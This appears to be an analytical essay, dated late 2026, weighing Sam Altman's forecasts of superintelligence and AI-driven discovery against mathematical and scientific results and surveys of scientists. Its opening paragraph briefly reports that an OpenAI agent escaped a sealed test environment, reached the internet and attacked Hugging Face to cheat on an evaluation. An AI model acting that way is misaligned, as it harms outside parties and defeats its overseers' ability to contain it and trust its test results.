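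The timing made the remark sound more alarming than he probably intended. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group whether this showed Altman was right. Jackson said it didn't, because the agent was pursuing a task people had given it and OpenAI could still shut it down.

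Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, gave a fuller rebuttal in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They used the mathematician Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition of the singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. They argued that current systems do neither. Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and they don't change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. They also rejected the idea of machines surpassing people, arguing that there is no single scale of intelligence on which to compare them.

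Fixed weights don't rule out AI improving itself, because one model could design and train a better one, which could then do the same. Riemer and Peter's stronger argument was that people still start and run every such loop. Altman agreed on the facts in November, when he said that OpenAI's models were not designing their successors without human supervision. So the singularity, by Vinge's definition, had not begun in July.

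Their argument about the ladder is a problem for definitions that treat superintelligence as a higher score on one scale, but not for Altman's June definition, which requires only a new scientific result and doesn't rank minds.

Altman was presumably using "singularity" as he does in his essay, where it "happens bit by bit" and each wonder soon becomes routine. A singularity of that sort has no clear start date, which may be why he could place it in the present in July and in the near future in December, and which also means that no event could prove him wrong.

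### Limits on superintelligence

Altman's tone became more cautious in the autumn. "I don't want to go too doomer here," he told Axios (2026) in September, adding that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable. On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their main reason, which is that people may be unable to control a system they cannot begin to understand, even if it shares their goals. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, and a laboratory would have to show its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold.

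Altman said more about self-improvement on the a16z podcast of 6 December. He said his confidence that "nothing goes wrong for people" after full recursive self-improvement starts was "not super-high", Sanders reported. According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted "common limits" on how fast and how far it could go, and called this a regretful conclusion for someone who by nature favours faster technology. He didn't think the limit on intelligence had to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too.

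By then he had stopped using the June definition. In autumn 2025 he had seen only "a glimmer of AI doing new science" in GPT-5, he told the economist Tyler Cowen (*My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, Cowen 2025). On the a16z podcast he said that current models were "obviously capable of net new discovery". Such models would already be superintelligent by his June 2025 standard, unless the word "autonomously" excludes them, yet he was proposing limits on superintelligence as something still to come. The limits also depend on comparing AI with people, as the usual definition does.

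These limits may conflict with the discoveries he wants. They are meant to keep AI within human understanding, but he predicted on the same podcast that the next models would invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps even nanobots or a space elevator. The two are compatible if people can understand and check results they could never have found, as they often can with a mathematical proof. It is less clear that this would work for a complicated new organism or the design of a more capable AI.

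Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the November proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, and noted that it refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is useful for comparing models, but language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, so it is hard to see how perplexity alone could show how far ahead of people an AI is. Downes is a little harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards would be a real constraint if someone outside the company judged the demonstration. But a movable limit with no agreed number would not yet stop anyone from building anything.

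## AI discoveries up to December 2026, set against Altman's dates

Altman's dates for AI discoveries and superintelligence come from outside the podcast episode, most of them from 2025.

| When | Where | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Essay, "The Intelligence Age" | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2033 |
| June 2025 | Essay, "The Gentle Singularity" | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" will likely arrive | 2026 |
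| August 2025 | Interview with Cleo Abram | "most people agree that there has been an AI-driven significant new discovery" | Late 2027 |
| September 2025 | Die Welt | It will be "very plausible" for AI to make discoveries that people cannot make on their own | "Another couple of years", so about September 2027 |
| September 2025 | Die Welt | Models will do things that people cannot | 2030 |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI's research goals | An automated "research intern", then an automated AI researcher | September 2026, then March 2028 |
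| December 2026 | Amazon Web Services conference | AI progress will keep accelerating | Through 2027 |

Some of these forecasts would be hard to get wrong. Altman wrote only of "novel insights", and an insight can be small. The Die Welt remarks, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2026), are looser still, because a discovery can be plausible even if no one makes it. The latest forecast, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), includes no measure of acceleration.

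Altman's bet with Abram is the most useful of his predictions because it specifies an event and a deadline. According to The Singju Post, he added that some people might be satisfied by early 2026 and others only by late 2027, depending on what they counted as significant. He thought the models mainly lacked "cognitive power". The models had just reached gold-medal standard on contest problems that take a great mathematician about an hour and a half each, while a significant new theorem might take a top mathematician a thousand hours.

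### 2025: small results and a false alarm

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro a recent paper on optimisation and asked it to improve one of the bounds. The model produced a better bound with a proof, which Bubeck checked himself. The result was new in that the model hadn't copied it, but a revised version of the paper with a stronger bound was already online.

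In October Kevin Weil, who runs OpenAI's science programme, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He had taken their status from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, where "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. This was useful, since some of the papers were obscure enough for a specialist to have missed them, but it wasn't a discovery. Bloom called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it.

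OpenAI was more careful in November. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck et al., 2025) collected cases from several sciences in which researchers had worked with the model, including four new results in mathematics that the human authors verified. In one biology case, given an unpublished chart of immune cells, GPT-5 proposed a mechanism that the laboratory had spent months looking for. The scientists had chosen the question and done the experiments. In January 2026, Weil still described AI as a "scientific collaborator" in OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), which was a fair description of what it had done so far.

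### Mathematics in 2026

The first major result came in May and concerned a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. Placing the points one unit apart in a line gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs could grow no faster than *n* to a power that approaches 1 as *n* increases.

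An OpenAI model disproved this. OpenAI (2026) explained that the old grid corresponds to a simple extension of the whole numbers, and that the model replaced it with more complicated number systems whose additional symmetries produce more unit distances. The model's arrangements have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit as *n* increases.

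The model was general-purpose, and the problem was one of a set OpenAI was using for evaluation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't credited very similar ideas in the literature, and that this would be malpractice in a person who knew of them. Those earlier ideas make the result less original, but it was still new, and it fulfills Altman's forecast of "novel insights" in 2026 seven months before the year ended.

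Results then came faster than people could read them, and mathematicians increasingly relied on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in steps small enough for a computer to check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written. A person still has to check that the theorem is the intended one, but that takes much less time than reading the proof. Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts months or years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and two months later the company could do it in 30 hours.

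In August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote the Lean versions. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, so that a smooth flow develops an infinite value in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians showed that they can, and that Lean had checked the proof. The search took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Rumours about where the proof had come from were already circulating among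 mathematicians, and Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved, that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that the company had already withdrawn three proofs. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them, a high rate for problems that professionals had failed to solve.

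One of those papers contains a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from the standard estimate. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. Under the full hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, which would limit the error to roughly the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10¹⁶, these limits are around 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

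OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The best known is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and formalised it in Lean the next day. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

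Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November. By his account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers within a day. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

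Four days later OpenAI settled how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, grows with their size. The school method needs about *n*³ operations for *n*-by-*n* matrices, and decades of research had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. In October OpenAI's models found a method with an exponent of 9/4, which outside researchers have since proved independently, and in November they showed that no method can have a lower exponent. Lean has checked the exponent. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by a little under five, compared with eight for the school method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the answer was a surprise, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

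On 4 December OpenAI posted six more papers, on the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture was that any space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere is also the same for the purposes of calculus. The model found a counterexample, and the proof was checked in Lean. The papers also contain broader results, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof covers only one, as GeekRadar pointed out in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

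### Results outside mathematics

There is much less evidence of AI discoveries in other sciences. Altman and Mayne discussed finding new science in old data on the podcast, and OpenAI's best example of this is a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research. Thousands of agents spent 32 minutes on existing data from millions of mouse brain cells, linking the effects of disrupting particular genes to published research. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that they identified possible biological mechanisms "for scientists to test". These are hypotheses, and they hardly count as discoveries until a laboratory confirms one.

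*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's general models designed new proteins meant to attach to particular targets, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs worked. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. To become a drug, a protein that binds must also be safe and have a useful effect.

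In physics, GPT-6 Astra contributed to work on the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them. It helped turn an idea for defining the theory on a grid of points into a detailed proof. OpenAI calls this definition a "candidate" on its *Science* page. The result is closer to mathematics than to a finding about nature, because no experiment was involved.

The difference is probably due largely to how hard results are to check. An AI system can try a proof thousands of times and use Lean to reject the failures, at little cost beyond computing. A biologist would need money and years to test a thousand hypotheses. Williams also suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. The protein results are limited evidence against that.

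### Scoring the late-2027 bet

Altman has already won his bet with Abram if mathematics counts, but not otherwise. The discovery is the answer to whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which mathematicians had wanted to know since 1859 and which is clearly significant.

But Collison's question, which Abram passed on, excluded mathematics. Altman still used a mathematical theorem as his example of how far the models had to go, so he may not have taken the exclusion very seriously. Someone who had bet against him could fairly hold him to the question he was asked, though, and none of the results in biology or physics meets that standard. The protein designs come closest, but they are inventions more than discoveries, and their importance will depend on what people can do with them.

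No poll yet settles whether Altman's other condition, that "most people agree", has been met. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) reports surveys from August in which 39% of American adults, and 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The surveys didn't measure whether people think AI has already made a significant discovery, and a discovery can be significant without deserving a Nobel Prize. They also came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis results.

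As of December 2026, Altman's prediction has not come true on the terms of the question, but there is a year left. It probably will if even one of the many hypotheses AI is now producing turns out to be important and right.

His forecast to Die Welt needs a different test because it was about discoveries that humans "cannot make on their own". Even the Riemann proof may not qualify. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, it will show that a person could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, though an error in it wouldn't show that nobody could.

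### How much the AI did alone

Altman's June 2025 definition gave two ways for a system to count as superintelligence, the first being to discover new science autonomously. The unit-distance result is the clearest case of this, because people picked the problem and checked the answer but no one steered the model towards the proof. The Riemann proof is far more famous but much weaker evidence of autonomy, because Alpöge guided the search. The October release is hard to judge because, as Leech and colleagues noted, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

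If mathematics counts as science, an AI system met this part of the definition in May 2026, when even Altman still described superintelligence as yet to come. This suggests the definition was too easy to meet, because research involves deciding which problems are worth posing as well as solving well-posed ones.

OpenAI's measurements of its own research better show how well AI does the rest of the job. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its "research intern" goal, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* the company's claim that agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers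 work.

A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), suggests that the intern is less dependable. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The agents can sometimes do a few days' work, but they need a lot of supervision.

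Altman was less guarded in Abu Dhabi in early November. He said that at the start of the year AI was "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientists", but "now it’s mostly smarter than them". Landymore (2026) was openly sceptical in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*. Altman had a good case by then if "smarter" is taken narrowly to mean solving hard, well-defined problems, but OpenAI's own figures count against his claim if it includes running a research project.

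### How much it helps scientists

The second way to qualify was to greatly increase what people can discover. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week could then do the same work in about 33, or about 1.2 times as fast. This is well below the two or three times that Altman said scientists were already reporting in June 2025, and far below the ten times needed to do a decade's research in a year. Scientists may also misjudge the time they save, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

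In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* is more upbeat. It covers more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT, 68% of whom used it to develop research ideas, and 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But people who already use a product are likely to think well of it, and the 98% figure reflects expectations rather than measured gains. On the evidence so far, AI noticeably helps scientists but doesn't yet meet the second part of Altman's definition.

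### Whether a proof is enough

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want, and that companies were harming the subject by treating the problems as a benchmark. Tao, one of the signatories, had explained to Dwarkesh Patel in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

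The Riemann proof is an example of what they were worried about. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, which almost all of them already believed, but they can't yet say why. Knowing that it is true still has some value, because many published theorems assume the hypothesis and are now proved outright.

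The work that followed the unit-distance result is the best reply to the medallists. Bloom, who had bluntly corrected OpenAI the year before, asked in the companion paper whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has far more to offer this kind of geometry than they had suspected. By August OpenAI could list five follow-up papers by other researchers. In one, Bloom and three colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, another old problem of Erdős's. The conjecture was that a set of numbers must produce a great many different sums or a great many different products.

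So an AI proof can lead to understanding, at least when it is short enough for people to read and contains an idea they can use elsewhere. Reaching that understanding took a group of experts a few months for a single result. The October release alone covered 372 problems. OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise the reading, which suggests it knows that producing proofs is no longer the slow part.
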